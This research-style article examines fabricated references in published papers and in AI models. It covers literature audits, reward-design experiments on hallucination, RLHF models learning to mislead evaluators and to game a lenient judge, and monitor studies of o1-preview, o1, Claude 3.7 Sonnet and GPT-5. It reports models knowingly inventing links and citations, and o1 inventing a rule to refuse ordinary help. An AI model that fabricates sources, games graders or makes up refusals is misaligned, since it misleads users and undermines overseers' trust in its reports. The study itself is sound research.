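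In *Fabricated citations*, published in *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University and elsewhere checked 97.1 million references in 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Most affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, though Topaz described one in which 18 of 30 were fake.

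According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the automated checker had a precision of 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged may be real. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers the team flagged remain uncorrected.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, carried out the second audit. (They are a different team from Zhao, Tang and Qian, who tested prompts.) They looked for the titles of 111 million references in two large databases, used a language model to discard entries that weren't academic works, and searched Google Scholar for what was left. Some references still had no match, but that was also true before ChatGPT came out, because databases have gaps and software misreads titles. The researchers treated the earlier rate as ordinary error and attributed the rise since then to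 language models. In simplified form,

invented references = all references × (share unmatched now − share unmatched before ChatGPT).

By August 2025 the rise was 0.21 percentage points on bioRxiv (a biology preprint site), 0.27 in PubMed Central (an archive of biomedical papers), 0.39 on arXiv, and 1.91 on SSRN (which hosts social science). Projecting these figures to the end of the year gives 146,932 invented references for 2025.

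| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million from PubMed Central's open-access collection | 2.5 million from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central |
| References | 97.1 million | 111 million |
| What the total counts | Individual references that no database contained | The rise in unmatched references over the earlier rate |
| Total | 4,046 from January 2023 to February 2026 | 146,932 for 2025, partly projected |

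Zhao and colleagues cover more fields, but this explains little of the gap, because nearly two thirds of their monthly total comes from PubMed Central. They examined a 10% sample of that archive's recent papers and scaled the result up. The two audits can be compared on PubMed Central. According to figures in HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, Topaz found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in late 2025, or one in 7,600 references at about 39 references per paper. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% is one in 370, about 20 times as high.

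A likely reason is that Topaz's team left out references without PubMed identifiers, a limitation that Practical Neurology reports. A reference to a paper that doesn't exist will often have no identifier, so this rule may have removed many of the fakes before the check began. The team also measured how many of its flags were right but not how many fabrications it missed, so its total is best read as a minimum.

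Zhao and colleagues also call their estimate conservative, partly because they accept a title if several papers cite it, which lets through any invented reference that has spread. But their method could also overcount, because anything else that made references harder to match after 2022, such as more citations of obscure reports, would add to the total. The true rate for their four archives is probably between the two audits' rates, and closer to the higher one if the missing identifiers matter as much as they seem to.

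Zhao and colleagues estimated that arXiv's moderators, who screen submissions but don't systematically check references, let through 78.8% of nonexistent citations. They also looked at 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that were later published in journals, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions. Some of these may be real works that are missing from the databases, so nobody had a reason to remove them.

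Expertise in language models doesn't seem to help much with catching invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found 20 papers with them at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 275 in 2025, or 2.59% of that year's papers. At EMNLP 2025, one of these conferences, nearly 70% of the affected papers were in the main tracks and the rest were in workshops.

None of these audits can show whether a tool produced a given reference, or which one. Topaz's team lists paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) and deliberate misconduct as other possible sources. Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggested heavy use of language models. This makes the models a likely cause of the overall rise, but it doesn't show that they produced any particular reference. An author may also have copied an invented reference from someone else's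 paper.

The audits also don't measure how often models invent references, because authors remove some and never use others. They don't show that training made the invented references convincing, either. Zhao and colleagues found that when the authors named in an invented reference were real people, they had 68.8% more publications than authors in comparable real references. A model rewarded for looking credible might well produce prominent names, but a model that only predicts common names from its training text would too.

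The results are a sobering test of human checking, but they don't carry over directly to raters. Reviewers volunteer their time to assess a whole paper and may never look at the reference list, while a rater's main task could be checking that list.

### From public judges to a company's graders

One company may train with a judge much like the public ones, while another may give its judge a search tool or also run a link checker. The experiments show that leniency is possible, and probably the default for a judge without search, but they can't show that it shaped any particular model. In the Bayes calculation from the first section, they raise the starting odds that graders were lenient, but they don't establish how likely invented references would be to persist under strict grading.

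Both the size and the direction of a bias matter. Even a small preference for cited answers could add up over many training updates, whereas a judge that switches its verdict toward and away from the cited answer equally often would only add noise. The direction varies across the public results. In Hou and colleagues' larger set, Skywork-Critic, the judge built to supply rewards, was 12.8 points less likely to choose an answer for each standard deviation by which that answer led in citations. A model trained against that judge might learn to cite each source less often.

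Graders may also have learned from few examples with references. Hou and colleagues searched for public collections of human preferences in which both answers had citations and found only two they could use. If companies' private collections also have few such examples, their reward models would have to score references using what they learned from other kinds of answers.

Naboulsi tested whether released models write the way a careless grader would reward. He built a grader that judged citations only by surface features, such as their number and format, and not by whether they existed. It preferred the answers of a post-trained OLMo 2 model to those of its base version in 86% of 3,600 pairs, and in 79% of pairs whose citation counts differed by at most one. But the base model averaged only 0.09 citations per answer, against 1.31 for the post-trained one, so the grader was largely detecting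 which model cited anything at all. Training a model to follow instructions could produce that difference without any reward for fake references.

The oldest experiments may be the most useful for the hypothesis about o1-preview. OpenAI released that model in September 2024, so any AI grader used to train it would have been more like the judges Ye and colleagues tested than the judges of 2026. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, which changed its verdict about three times as often when they added a fake citation to one answer as when it simply judged the same pair again. Fake citations affected it least when they were web addresses, the kind of source o1-preview made up.

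## What happens to invented references when the reward changes?

Invented references can become far more common during post-training. Zain Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* tested three open model families at each stage of training. On questions about real but rarely cited work, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the finished ones.

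Most of the rise in invented references came in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers and no grader scores the model's own answers, so careless grading doesn't explain most of it. Preference training then raised the rate somewhat, and the last stage made no difference. Part of the rise also reflects how rarely base models cite anything, as with OLMo 2 in the previous section.

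Naboulsi also changed the prompt while keeping the models fixed. Asking for at least two citations raised the share of post-trained models' answers with a fabrication from 34% to 74%, while asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it to only about 45%. The request for sources clearly matters, but the models could again simply be following instructions.

A stronger test is to change the reward. In the cleanest design, researchers train copies of one model on the same questions with different graders, then count the references each copy invents. Any difference beyond chance must come from the grading.

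### Rewarding references that exist

Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student project for Stanford's reinforcement learning course CS224R, rewarded a model for references that a program could find. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered medical questions from memory. The program looked up each reference in two bibliographic databases, and each answer received

reward = (references found − 2 × references not found) ÷ all references − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation.

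An answer with no references scored −1. Otherwise, each reference that passed the check added 1, each that failed subtracted 2, and the total was divided by the number of references. In one example, on irritable bowel syndrome, two of the untrained model's eight references passed, as did five of the trained model's nine. Before the small deduction for uncited sentences, the untrained model scored (2 − 12)/8 = −1.25 and the trained model scored (5 − 8)/9 = −0.33.

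Goyal trained the model on questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each. After 750 training questions, the share of references that failed the check fell from 85.5% to 76.7%, and the share of answers in which every reference failed fell from 39% to 28%. Further training raised the reference failure rate slightly, to 79.7% after all 1,479 questions. Goyal used the test questions to choose the best point in training, which probably makes the improvement look slightly larger than it is.

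The model gave 7.7 references per answer after training and 7.2 before, so it didn't improve by citing less. Goyal also checked whether it was gaming the reward, and found that it wasn't reusing a few safe references across questions or piling citations onto single sentences. Answers with positive scores averaged 2.5 references before training and 7.5 after. Goyal considers this one of the two most decisive tests, but the percentages in the report imply that only about three answers before training and four after it had positive scores.

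Leaving out DOIs was a simpler way to score better, and the audit did not account for it. The program rejected any reference whose DOI led to a different paper, even if the paper named in the reference was real. The model could therefore make a corrupted citation pass by omitting the wrong DOI, without recalling any more papers. During training, the share of references with a DOI fell from 54% to 14%. Goyal could measure the effect of leaving out DOIs by removing them from the untrained model's references and checking those references again.

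The reward also did not depend on relevance. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on that question, while the trained model cited better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia.

Even at its best, the trained model got about three in four references wrong. The program's errors explain little of this. It missed about 7.7% of real references in a test, and correcting for that would lower the final failure rate by only two percentage points. More likely, a small model retains few papers. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a failure rate of 68.5% without this training, lower than the small model's rate after training.

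The model kept inventing references even though it would have scored higher on average by giving none, which poor memory doesn't explain. Under Goyal's formula, citing beats citing nothing only if more than a third of the references pass, and even the best version managed less than a quarter. But training can only strengthen what a model tries, and this one presumably almost never tried giving no references. It could also have kept only its surest references, but it would have had to recognise them, and small Llama models did poorly at this when Agrawal and colleagues questioned them.

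### Rewarding citations to retrieved pages

Search makes it much easier to ensure that a cited source exists. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) were early attempts to reward answers supported by sources. Both systems quoted passages from pages they had retrieved and were trained on people's judgements of the answers and the evidence.

*DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model for deep research, automates much of this judgement. Every retrieved passage has an ID, and one part of the reward is

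format reward = cited IDs that match a retrieved passage ÷ all cited IDs.

An answer that cites ten IDs, one of them made up, scores 0.9 on this part of the reward. A model could get full marks here by citing the same real passage throughout, so a language model also judges whether the cited passages support each claim. Full support earns 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. The judge also decides whether claims without a citation need one.

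*ATTRICITE* (2026) prevents invented references by design. Its 4-billion-parameter model must identify the paper that a passage originally cited. It can take up to five actions, such as searching or inspecting a paper, and must answer with a paper it has retrieved. The reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Restricting answers to retrieved papers removes the need for a penalty for fabricated citations, but the model can still choose the wrong paper, and the restriction doesn't help when a model writes from memory.

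### Rewarding "I don't know"

The clearest evidence about guessing comes from short factual questions. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the Llama model that Goyal used. Each copy earned 1 point for a right answer and lost 1 for a wrong one. One copy also lost a point for declining to answer, while another scored zero. The table gives averages over four sets of questions, which the models answered from memory.

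| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Declining scores −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Declining scores 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The first reward scores declining the same as an error, so the model learned to answer everything. Changing one number in the reward cut wrong answers by two thirds and lowered right answers by about six points. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, responded in the same way, and its wrong answers fell from 70.6% under the first reward to 12.9% under the second.

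A model can learn when to decline without anyone measuring its confidence, because training strengthens whichever attempts at a question score above their group's average. When declining scores zero, it beats the average whenever more of the attempts are wrong than right, so the model learns to decline questions it usually gets wrong. When declining scores −1, like a wrong answer, every attempt in a group of only wrong answers and refusals gets the same score, so the model learns nothing from that group.

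This Llama model already declined 15% of the time before training, so the reward had existing refusals to strengthen. That may be why Wei and colleagues got a much larger effect than Goyal did, although a short answer is also easier to withhold than a reference in the middle of a medical explanation.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining in smaller steps, on a set of questions that came with retrieved documents. If declining scores a, a model with probability p of being right gains by answering when p − (1 − p) > a, or

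p > (1 + a)/2.

| Reward for declining | Worth answering if more than | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% sure | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% sure | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% sure | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% sure | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wrong answers fall at every step, as we would expect if the reward controls the guessing. The loss of right answers also grows, from 2.6 points at the first step to 6.1 at the last, while the reduction in wrong answers shrinks from 12.6 points to 3.6.

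Other ways of teaching a model to decline can make it decline problems it could have solved. Wei and colleagues trained another copy to imitate "I don't know" on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts. On school mathematics, this copy declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%. The original model had solved 83.0%, and the copy trained with a neutral reward for declining solved 84.6%.

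### Rewarding accuracy in long answers

A long answer resembles a reference list more than a short answer does, because some of its claims can be right and others wrong. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2025), a study from Meta, used a checker that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for evidence on each.

They began with a simple reward for factual accuracy, and the model learned to write shorter, less detailed answers. Rewarding detail as well created another loophole. When the question was who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed a large number of correct facts about immigration law. The final reward has a third part to prevent this:

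reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × W.

F is the number of true claims, and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets how much detail counts, and μ sets how much overall quality counts.

For example, five claims that are all true score 5/6 = 0.83 on the first term, while 50 claims of which 40 are true score 40/51 = 0.78. The short answer scores higher on accuracy alone, but even a small λ reverses the order. With all three parts, the rate of false claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points on six benchmarks, and the answers contained 23% more true claims. The judge still preferred them to the original model's answers more than half the time.

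The original software took about two minutes to check a single answer, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had to cut this to under five seconds before they could use it in training. Speed is therefore an ordinary reason a developer might use a grader that doesn't look things up.

Some graders also check the reasoning. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) rewards a model both for a correct answer and for each sentence of reasoning that the evidence supports. With such a grader, a model would lose reward for reaching the right answer through made-up facts.

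### Training against graders that can be fooled

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the opposite case, where the reward has the same weaknesses as hurried human graders. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward-model method described in the first section.

In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for this task, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and one on general votes between chatbots. In the other task, the model wrote programs and received a reward when they passed the two easiest tests, which imitates how the evaluators checked code. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program.

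| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from chatbot votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' output more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but it was hardly more correct. On the questions, they chose between two answers and were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. They hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on each question for both the original and the trained model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

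The question-answering models made up evidence before this training that was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and they made up more convincing evidence after it. In one case, the trained model supported its answer with invented statistics, and an evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." An invented reference could persuade an evaluator in a similar way, although this experiment didn't test references.

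Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong answers convincing. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and the size of the effect may differ in larger ones.

AI judges can be fooled even when they have the correct answer. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accident in one of 16 training runs. In that run and 11 others, GPT-4o compared the model's answers with the correct ones and rewarded those it judged to match. The model, a small Qwen, learned to add headings and bullet points. More than half of its answers to questions like those in training also had an invented section labelled "Key context".

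On 150 questions from SimpleQA, which weren't part of the training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of this model's responses as correct, up from 5.3% for the original model. Only 6.7% of all 150 responses contained the correct answer. GPT-4o gave nearly the same total each time it regraded them, so the result didn't depend on a single grading. Su's training curves show a much higher judged score, about 95%, and the post doesn't explain the gap.

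Su then asked GPT-4o to reformat other models' answers without changing their content. The answers' scores rose by 7 to 13 points, or by 12 to 17 when a stronger model did the reformatting. The judge probably favours structured answers, but the reformatting models may also have corrected some of them, and Su doesn't report checking for this.

The other 11 runs with this judge didn't learn the trick, and Su never saw it again after replacing the judge's long instructions with a five-line prompt. A weak grader therefore makes this exploitation possible but not certain. Two companies could use equally lenient graders and end up with models that invent supporting material at different rates.

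### What OpenAI reported about GPT-5 and GPT-5.4

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes giving GPT-5's reasoning model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. In some tasks, the web browser was switched off or returned errors, a situation in which earlier models had made up information. The table shows how often the new model and its predecessor, o3, gave deceptive responses in three tests.

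| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning model) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These tests closely resemble the training tasks, so they are weaker evidence about other situations. In conversations representative of real use, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and 2.1% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, and the card doesn't compare it with a copy trained without this reward. The same caution applies to the drop in flagged responses OpenAI reported from o1-preview to o1.

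OpenAI discusses the causes of deception in the card only in general terms. It says models may pick it up from pretraining text, or learn in reinforcement learning to trick fallible graders because success earns a high reward. It doesn't attribute invented references to either cause.

One kind of deception became more common in GPT-5. The model sometimes decided not to cite sources when its instructions required them. In many of these cases it had no relevant source, so it could only have complied by citing something irrelevant or made up. Saying that it had found no source would have been better.

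OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists a related behaviour, "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which OpenAI had earlier reported as a deceptive behaviour of GPT-5.1 Thinking. The label suggests that the model used the calculator to get around a requirement to cite sources, but the card doesn't explain what in training caused this. Developers who penalise bad citations should probably also check that their models still cite sources when they should.

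### Changing a habit and creating it

The experiments show that a reward can raise or lower the rate at which a model makes things up, but not that any particular reward created the invented references in a released model. A penalty could reduce them whether they came from prediction error, imitated examples or an earlier reward. Wen and colleagues' models made up evidence before the reward training began, and in Naboulsi's data most of the rise came from a stage without a reward.

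The results also affect the Bayes calculation in the first section. After Goyal's model was trained against a database check, three quarters of its references still failed the check. A small model that writes references from memory therefore seems likely to keep inventing them even under strict grading, so its invented references are weak evidence of lenient grading.

Invented references are stronger evidence of what training rewarded when they come from a large model that can often recognise its own inventions and is allowed to decline. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that even a modest change in the reward could have taught such a model to leave many of them out. If it still supplies them, its graders may have accepted fakes or given too little credit for declining. A company could test these explanations by retraining the model twice, once with a grader that looks up every reference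 and once with more credit for declining, and keeping everything else the same.

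## What did the reasoning traces of o1-preview and o1 show?

An answer alone can't show whether a model mistook an invented reference for a real one. A reasoning trace might, if the model wrote down what it could and couldn't find before answering. OpenAI (2024) looked for statements like this in o1-preview's traces and published the results in September in the model's system card, a safety report released with a model. In December, OpenAI (2024) reported repeating the study on the full o1 model.

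Both studies used about 100,000 synthetic prompts instead of real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o acted as a monitor, reading each trace and final answer to flag deception, meaning that the monitored model knowingly gave incorrect information or left out something crucial in a way that could create a false belief. The monitor gave a reason for each flag, and OpenAI grouped the reasons into categories.

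| | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 102,443 | 102,443 |
| Flagged as deceptive | 811 (0.79%) | 180 (0.17%) |
| – Intentional hallucinations | 389 (0.38%) | 43 (0.04%) |
| – Unintentional hallucinations | 183 (0.18%) | not listed |
| – Overconfident answers | 18 (0.02%) | not listed |
| – Hallucinated policies | not listed | 91 (0.09%) |
| – Other | 221 (0.22%) | 46 (0.04%) |

OpenAI calls a hallucination intentional when the trace contains some evidence that the model was aware it was giving false or made-up information. It says both models did this mainly when users asked for articles, websites, books or similar sources, which the models couldn't easily check without internet search.

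Many of the remaining flags had little to do with deception in the ordinary sense. Half of o1's were for hallucinated policies. For example, when a user wanted a study plan for an application to a Chinese university, o1 invented a rule in its reasoning against helping with application essays, called the request "doping" and refused. Flags in the "other" category included answers cut off because the conversation had grown too long.

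The categories also overlap. In OpenAI's example of an overconfident answer, o1-preview had to find a word that fit six clues about a game. It settled on "magic", wrote in its trace that it couldn't be sure, and considered telling the user that the word needed checking. It then answered "Magic" without a warning and described where the word appeared. This answer could reasonably count as an intentional hallucination too.

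### The brownie links

OpenAI published one trace from the 389 intentional cases. It comes from a long conversation about brownie recipes. The assistant had already given a recipe with a few references, and the user then asked for more.

At the start of the trace, o1-preview correctly interprets the request as one for more references about brownies. OpenAI cut the next part, which it describes as reasoning about what the references should look like. After the cut, o1-preview plans to list the references clearly, with proper formatting and descriptions, and to provide "actual or plausible links". The last line is "Remember, the model cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones."

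The answer opens with "Sure" and gives twelve references, none of which exist. The first is a recipe for fudgy brownies attributed to Sally's Baking Addiction, a real baking site. o1-preview invented both the link and a description of the page as explaining how to avoid common mistakes.

In the printed lines, o1-preview never considers telling the user that it can't check the links. A grader without search could judge most of what it plans, such as clear formatting and a description for each link. That fits the lenient-grader explanation and is why Demski and Sahil based their hypothesis about o1's training on this example. But a model that had only learned to present lists neatly might write the same plan, and the printed lines don't mention a grader or a score.

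The earlier references in the conversation may also matter, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they were real. If the assistant had invented those too, o1-preview could have been continuing the pattern.

The last line may be a rule that the model had learned, as the word "Remember" suggests. But the model may also have invented it, since the 91 hallucinated policies show that o1 sometimes reasoned from rules that OpenAI had never given it.

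### The detector papers

The December example is weaker. After a long conversation about various detectors, a user asked o1 to cite papers on the problem. OpenAI says the trace suggests that o1 knew it couldn't make up or find references but provided some anyway.

The printed part of the trace contains no such admission. o1 writes that the request follows a discussion of certain topics and that it will give references on them. It then lists four, starting with a 2018 article on X-ray optics credited to Souza and Santos in the *Journal of Synchrotron Radiation*, with volume, issue and page numbers. The admission may be in a passage that OpenAI cut, but without it, the printed part looks like the output of any other model writing references from memory.

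OpenAI is also less sure that these references are fake. It ran a quick search for the first one, couldn't find it, and concluded that it may be a hallucination. It doesn't report checking the other three.

### How reliable were the flags?

OpenAI tested the monitor on a small internal set of deceptive and honest answers from o1-preview, and the monitor classified 92% of them correctly. This doesn't mean that 92% of the 811 flags were right. Presumably, nearly all of the 102,443 answers were honest, so even a low rate of error on honest answers could produce a lot of false flags:

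false flags ≈ 102,443 × share of honest answers wrongly flagged.

If the monitor had wrongly flagged 8% of honest answers, it would have raised about 8,200 false flags, ten times its actual total, so its error rate on honest answers must have been below about 0.8%. Most of its mistakes on the small test set were probably missed deception, or else the honest answers in that set were unusually hard to classify.

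Below 0.8%, the reliability of the flags still depends heavily on the exact rate.

| Honest answers wrongly flagged | False flags | Correct flags | Share of the 811 that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 102 | 709 | 87% |
| 0.4% | 410 | 401 | 49% |
| 0.7% | 717 | 94 | 12% |

A small test set can't distinguish between these rates. If the monitor flagged none of 100 honest answers, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. OpenAI doesn't report the size of the test set or how many of the 811 flags people confirmed by reading the traces.

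The second study suggests that most of the flags in the first were correct. The monitor raised only 180 flags on o1's answers, so at most 180 of those were false. If it was equally likely to flag an honest answer from either model, then no more than about 180 of o1-preview's 811 flags were false, and at least 78% were correct. The two studies have exactly the same number of answers, so they probably used the same prompts, which makes the assumption more plausible. The assumption would fail if o1-preview's style of reasoning set off the monitor more often than o1's did.

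A correct flag doesn't establish whether o1-preview knew it was inventing something. The monitor first classified an answer as deceptive, and whether it then applied the label "intentional" depended on its interpretation of the trace. OpenAI doesn't report the accuracy of that label separately.

The monitor will also have missed some inventions. OpenAI doesn't mention giving it a search tool, so it would have had to recognise a fake source from memory or from an admission in the trace. If o1-preview listed ten invented papers without comment, the monitor could easily have missed them. The 0.56% of answers it flagged as hallucinations of either kind is certainly not o1-preview's overall error rate, since OpenAI recorded that the model answered 44% of questions wrong on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions discussed earlier.

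### How often per request for sources?

A rate of 0.38% sounds low, but the denominator includes every prompt, and most of them presumably didn't ask for sources. The more useful figure is

intentional hallucinations ÷ requests for sources,

and OpenAI doesn't report how many requests for sources there were. The table shows what the rate would be under three guesses, if all the intentional hallucinations came from such requests.

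| Prompts that asked for sources | Number of requests | Rate for o1-preview | Rate for o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 512 | 76% | 8% |
| 1% | 1,024 | 38% | 4% |
| 5% | 5,122 | 8% | 1% |

If one prompt in 200 asked for sources, the monitor's labels imply that o1-preview knowingly invented them in most of its answers to those prompts. The fault was fairly uncommon if the share was one in 20. OpenAI could find the actual share by counting the requests.

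These are also counts of answers, not references. The brownie answer, with its twelve fake links, counts once.

### Did o1-preview know the links were fake?

OpenAI found the results encouraging, because the monitor found no case in which either model tried to deceive a user for any reason other than satisfying the request. It also suggested that deceptive behaviour might come from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It wrote that training a model to prioritise user satisfaction might produce overly agreeable or inaccurate answers. OpenAI raised this as a general possibility when it introduced the study, and didn't trace the 389 cases to any particular reward.

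Demski found the reassurance unconvincing because a user who asks for references wants real ones. o1-preview's own output to Demski had included the same point, and had added that fake links can mislead and frustrate users. Demski concluded that o1-preview had at least skipped an obvious check and, more plausibly, had tried to deceive the user despite understanding the request.

That reply shows that o1-preview could give the right answer when asked. But Demski's question made the right answer obvious by offering a choice between plausible-looking links and valid ones, and nothing in the brownie conversation made it obvious. One commenter objected that a model can state a value in one conversation and fail to apply it in another. Demski agreed, but doubted that this could explain so much apparent deception. Demski pointed out that other models also made up references, and found it surprising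 that o1-preview seemed to encourage itself to do so.

The writer Gwern Branwen questioned whether o1-preview knew the links were fake. A model that can't open web pages may still have memorized many addresses from its training text, and Branwen regularly relied on this when adding links to a website. Sally's Baking Addiction is a real site with many brownie recipes. When Branwen asked GPT-4o about the first link, it treated the address as real.

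Branwen also argued that "plausible" can mean reasonable rather than fake. For example, someone who has never looked up the Wikipedia article on brownies could still infer its address. On this reading, o1-preview was planning to give its best guesses.

Others replied that the trace contrasts "actual" with "plausible" links at the point where o1-preview writes that it can't retrieve anything. One was fairly confident that "plausible" therefore meant "not actual", but accepted that the evidence wasn't conclusive.

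The contrast does count against Branwen's reading, and so does the failure of all twelve links. If o1-preview had been recalling addresses with a 50% chance of getting each one right, the chance of missing all twelve would have been about one in 4,000. At 20% each, it would have been only 7%. OpenAI presumably picked the example because it was striking, so we can't treat it as a random sample, but these links were clearly not dependable memories.

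The trace is good evidence that o1-preview had not confirmed the links and did not plan to mention this, but much weaker evidence that it took each link to be fake, since a poor guess can still be sincere. The answer misled the user either way, because it presented unchecked links as sources and described pages that o1-preview had never opened.

Even an accurate grader could have rewarded sincere guesses in training, whereas deliberate fakes could have earned credit only from a lenient one. The brownie trace is consistent with either, and OpenAI printed no other trace from the 389, so we can't tell which was more common.

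While o1-preview was available, researchers could have tested the label "intentional" directly by showing the model each of its links in a fresh conversation and asking whether the page existed, as Agrawal and colleagues did with titles. If it had usually rejected the fake ones, the label would have much better support. Branwen ran a rough version of this test by asking a different model, GPT-4o, about a single link, and the result suggested that the fake was hard to recognise.

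### From 389 cases to 43

Intentional hallucinations fell ninefold, from 389 in o1-preview to 43 in o1. With this many answers, chance can't explain the fall. The change in categories can't explain it either, because even if all 46 of o1's "other" flags were intentional hallucinations, its total would be 89, less than a quarter of o1-preview's.

Fewer flags could mean that o1 invented fewer sources. It could also mean that o1 invented them about as often but wrote fewer admissions in its traces, or that the monitor was worse at spotting them. OpenAI reports the monitor's accuracy only for o1-preview's answers, so we don't know how accurate it was on o1's. Some of o1's cases may have been hard to catch, since the printed trace in the detector example contains no admission.

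OpenAI's other tests don't settle the matter, but they make a ninefold improvement in honesty about sources look less likely.

| | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA: right | 42% | 47% |
| SimpleQA: wrong | 44% | 44% |
| SimpleQA: neither (the remainder) | 14% | 9% |
| PersonQA: wrong | 23% | 20% |
| Ambiguous questions: correctly chose "unknown" | 63% | 96% |

PersonQA asks for facts about people. The ambiguous questions come from BBQ, a test of social bias, and don't contain enough information to answer. o1 was far better than o1-preview at identifying them as unanswerable. But on SimpleQA, where the models had to rely on memory, o1 gave just as many wrong answers as o1-preview and seems to have declined to answer less often. Writing references without search also relies on memory, so SimpleQA is probably the closer comparison.

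OpenAI doesn't say what changed in training between the two models, so even a real fall in invented sources wouldn't be evidence of a stricter grader. The share of each model's references that exist, measured on the same requests, would be useful but is missing.

### Later models

In the closest comparison, Anthropic examined 9,833 answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, using both synthetic and human-written prompts. An earlier Claude model read the reasoning traces and flagged 0.37% as deceptive, and 0.31% for knowingly giving hallucinated or incorrect information.

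The second figure is close to o1-preview's 0.38%, but it represents only about 30 conversations. Anthropic also used a broader definition that included answers that sounded confident after the model had expressed uncertainty in its trace. About 40% of the flagged cases of deception and hallucination involved role-play that called for some dishonesty. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic reports that people reviewed the flagged cases.

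One of Anthropic's examples shows more explicitly than the brownie trace that the model intended to invent references rather than recall them. A user asked for a scientific paper on how sugar affects the body, with several references. Claude wrote in its trace, "I'll invent credible scientific references", and produced a paper with more than 20 citations, many of them not real. Anthropic adds that Claude acknowledged in its trace that a real report should use real sources, yet the finished paper contained no warning.

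Even so, at least one of the four references that Anthropic prints is to a real article, which Claude recalled correctly after announcing that it would invent references. Stanhope and colleagues published a paper with that title in the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* in 2009, on the pages Claude gave.

In another of Anthropic's examples of this mismatch, a user asked Claude for the episodes in the third season of the television series *See*. Claude wrote in its trace that it didn't have the titles and should be open about this, then listed all eight correctly. A model can write that it lacks information and then supply it, so o1-preview's remark that it couldn't retrieve URLs doesn't establish which addresses it remembered.

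OpenAI's later studies use real conversations and count more kinds of deception, so their totals are higher.

| Model | Prompts or conversations | Flagged as deceptive | Flagged for knowingly false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Synthetic | 0.79% | 0.38% |
| o1 | Synthetic | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Synthetic and human-written | 0.37% | 0.31% |
| o3 | Representative of real use | 4.8% | no comparable figure |
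| GPT-5 (reasoning model) | Representative of real use | 2.1% | no comparable figure |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Real use before release | 1.6% | no comparable figure |

The later monitors also looked for behaviors such as false claims about using tools, and the prompts had changed, so the jump from 0.17% for o1 to 4.8% for o3 doesn't mean that deception became 28 times as common.

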